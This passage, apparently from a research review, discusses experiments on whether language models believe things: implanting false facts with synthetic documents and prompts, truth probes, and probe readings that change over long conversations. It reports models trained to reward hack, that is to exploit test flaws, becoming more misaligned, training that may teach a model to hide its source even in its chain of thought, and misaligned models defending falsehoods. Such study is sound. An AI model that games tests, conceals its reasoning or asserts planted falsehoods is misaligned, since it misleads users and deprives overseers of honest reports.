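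They then measured what they call belief depth, which is whether a belief affects related tasks, survives criticism and looks like genuine knowledge in the model's activations. For the cake fact, they asked the model to program a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the belief by telling the model that someone had just trained it on something false, or by having another model argue against the fact over four turns.

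The edited models did badly on most of these tests. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks, but often abandoned it under pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it, and sometimes argued for it to their opponent. Encouraging another model, Qwen 3 32B, to think for longer made almost no difference to the facts implanted in it with synthetic documents.

False claims held up better when they were more plausible to begin with. Models firmly adopted invented recent events, such as a golfer turning down a new league, and most technical falsehoods that sound reasonable, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Claims that contradict basic science held up poorly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated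 it.

The standard truth probes didn't distinguish prompting from document training. After either one, they usually scored the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. So a score that seemed to indicate belief could accompany a claim that the model soon stopped asserting.

Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes, using a smaller Llama model, to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed every invented event dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five dated before then. Detecting an implanted falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that wording.

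*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a later attempt to train a single model to believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen 3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tags. They counted a response as belief only if it was consistent with the fact and never mentioned the prompt as the source, even in the chain of thought. On simple questions about new facts, the rate of belief rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. But when a user repeatedly insisted that the fact was wrong, these models held on to it less often than models trained on documents about that one fact.

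They also used Gurnee and colleagues' word readout to look for words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the activations. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but not in the trained model, which processed the fact much as it would a true one. This result matters because further training had penalised the model for mentioning the prompt, which, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, could teach a model to hide its source without making it believe the fact any more firmly.

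### A test of later learning

A belief should also affect what a system learns next. Someone who thinks a colleague is joking will learn something different from the colleague's odd remarks than someone who thinks the colleague is serious. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) applied this idea to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test without doing the task. Models that learn to do this can become broadly misaligned, but a prompt during training that calls the behaviour acceptable can prevent the broader misalignment.

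Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then passed tests of belief depth adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It described reward hacking favorably, applied the idea in related tasks and continued to defend it in debate. But after training on coding problems with exploitable tests, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

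In a second experiment, models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views adopted those views when they later learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create new associations but do not easily override old ones. Since the implanted claim was partly a value judgement, the result may not apply to factual claims such as those about cake temperatures. It still shows that a model can pass several tests of belief without learning from new experience as a believer would.

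### Truth readings that change during a conversation

Probe readings can also change within minutes, without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, put yes/no questions to Gemma 3 27B at different points in a conversation. They read its activations for both possible answers and calculated a margin:

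margin = Σ [score(true answer) − score(false answer)]

For each question, the sum adds the true answer's score minus the false answer's. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −1, the question adds 4, and if the scores are swapped, it adds −4. A negative total means the probe scores the false answers as more factual overall than the true ones.

The first probe's output reversed when a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. The probe may have learned which answer the user wanted. A new probe was therefore trained on opposite-day examples as well, which forced it to rely on something that stayed the same when only the requested answer changed.

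Even this probe reversed in longer conversations. In one, the assistant began to describe the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, the margin for questions about chakras was negative, and the model's accuracy on them had fallen from 77.8% to 0%. On general science questions, its margin stayed roughly the same and its accuracy was still 95%. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect on questions about its consciousness. The effect was about the same whether Gemma had taken part in that conversation or the researchers had pasted in another model's replies.

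In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the reading switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play rather than changes in belief.

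*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift more broadly, as any change in a model's stated belief or choice of action after it reads more text. By that definition, the two sides of the scripted argument also have changing beliefs. The definition is useful for describing how models behave in long conversations, but it can't distinguish a change in belief from a change in role.

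### Whether role-play is shallow after all

These results show that role-play can change a model's representation of truth, though they seem to contradict Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that prompting changes it little. Gemma isn't the only exception, since Slocum and colleagues' prompts also reversed their probes.

The experiments asked the models about different things. Lampinen and colleagues asked about the subject the characters had just been discussing, whereas most of Darwin's 120 mistakes had never come up in the conversation, and the model had to infer from his identity which ones he would accept. A conversation may therefore change the readings for what a character has said or implied, but not for most of the character's other supposed beliefs. Gemma's stable answers to general science questions fit this explanation. The tests also used different models and different scales, so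 only an experiment that gave both kinds of question to one model could confirm it.

The two studies largely agree if "shallow" means local and easy to undo. The readings in the scripted argument changed with every speaker. When a user ended the chakra conversation by telling the assistant to review its answers for problems, the readings on that topic moved partway back.

But the chakra result weakens one argument for shallowness, which treats a probe's reading as what the model believes apart from the character it is playing. If the reading can change to match the character, one that still agrees with modern science is weaker evidence of a separate underlying belief. The conversation may just not have established the character enough yet to change the reading.

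In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) suggest what such a probe might be measuring. They gave models pairs of statements, such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". A model could judge the probability of the second statement on its own or on the assumption that the first is true. The probes' scores for the second statement generally depended on the first, and shifting the model's representation of the first towards "true" or "false" also changed the score for the second. After a long conversation about chakras, a high score may therefore mean "true, given what we have been saying". The model would then be supposing something, which people can do without believing anything new. This explanation is incomplete, because the probes also responded to unrelated statements that should have made no difference.

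### When behaviour and probes disagree

Sturgeon and colleagues found that the two kinds of evidence partly agree. When challenged, models with persona fine-tuning were more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores. They defended about 7% of claims one standard deviation below the average score and 27% of claims one standard deviation above it. But the correlation was only 0.21, so the probe score accounts for about 4% of the variation in which claims the models defended, and neither measure can substitute for the other.

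The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary facts, where one such claim was "Paris is the capital city of Germany". On Llama, however, the probe position of the false claims about ordinary facts moved by only +0.01. The probe therefore gives no sign that the model came to believe them, although its behaviour alone might suggest that it believed many kinds of falsehood.

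The probe may have missed the change. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that directions specific to one kind of truth are better at steering a model's behaviour than general ones, so a general probe's reading could stay the same while a more specific direction drove the answer. This explanation is less convincing for simple facts about capitals and mountains, because the probe learned from similar statements. A general tendency to defend its answers doesn't explain the pattern either, because the misaligned Llama defended falsehoods 56% of the time and truths only 35%. Training may have produced a character that, like a liar, tells people falsehoods and defends them without believing them.

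Each pattern favours a different candidate for the believer.

| Pattern | Example | Candidate it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A character asserts a falsehood, but the model gives it up when challenged and the probe hardly moves | Persona fine-tuning | The model, playing a part |
| The probe reading changes whenever the speaker changes | The scripted argument about consciousness | The persona within one conversation, or no one |
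| A prompt reverses the probe, but the claim collapses under pressure | Prompted facts | The model, with the instance only supposing the fact |
| Probe and behaviour change together, with no prompt | Plausible facts from synthetic documents | The model |
| Probe and behaviour change together, with the persona's prompt in place | Character training | The persona across conversations, or the model |
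| Behaviour changes and the probe doesn't | Misaligned models defending false facts about capitals | None clearly |

The first row is the best evidence so far for a player behind the character. It counts against Keeling and Street's suggestion that the model has no coherent psychology apart from its characters, although a defender could say that the default assistant is still present and knows the truth. The second row counts against the instance as the holder of the belief if the probe measures sincere belief, because a single instance should not keep changing its mind without new evidence. If the probe measures supposition instead, the instance is still a candidate and may be following both sides of the argument.

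The row on character training leaves the most uncertainty, because the character-trained models had the persona's prompt during the tests. To find out whose belief the training had changed, a researcher could train a model to be the novelist's faith healer, who thinks ibuprofen is harmless with warfarin. They could then remove the prompt, check that the default assistant had returned, and ask it for a packing list for a man on warfarin. If the model recommended ibuprofen without a warning only when speaking as the healer, the belief would belong to that persona. If the assistant also listed it without a warning, the false claim would have spread beyond the character, and it would be more plausible to attribute the belief to the weights.
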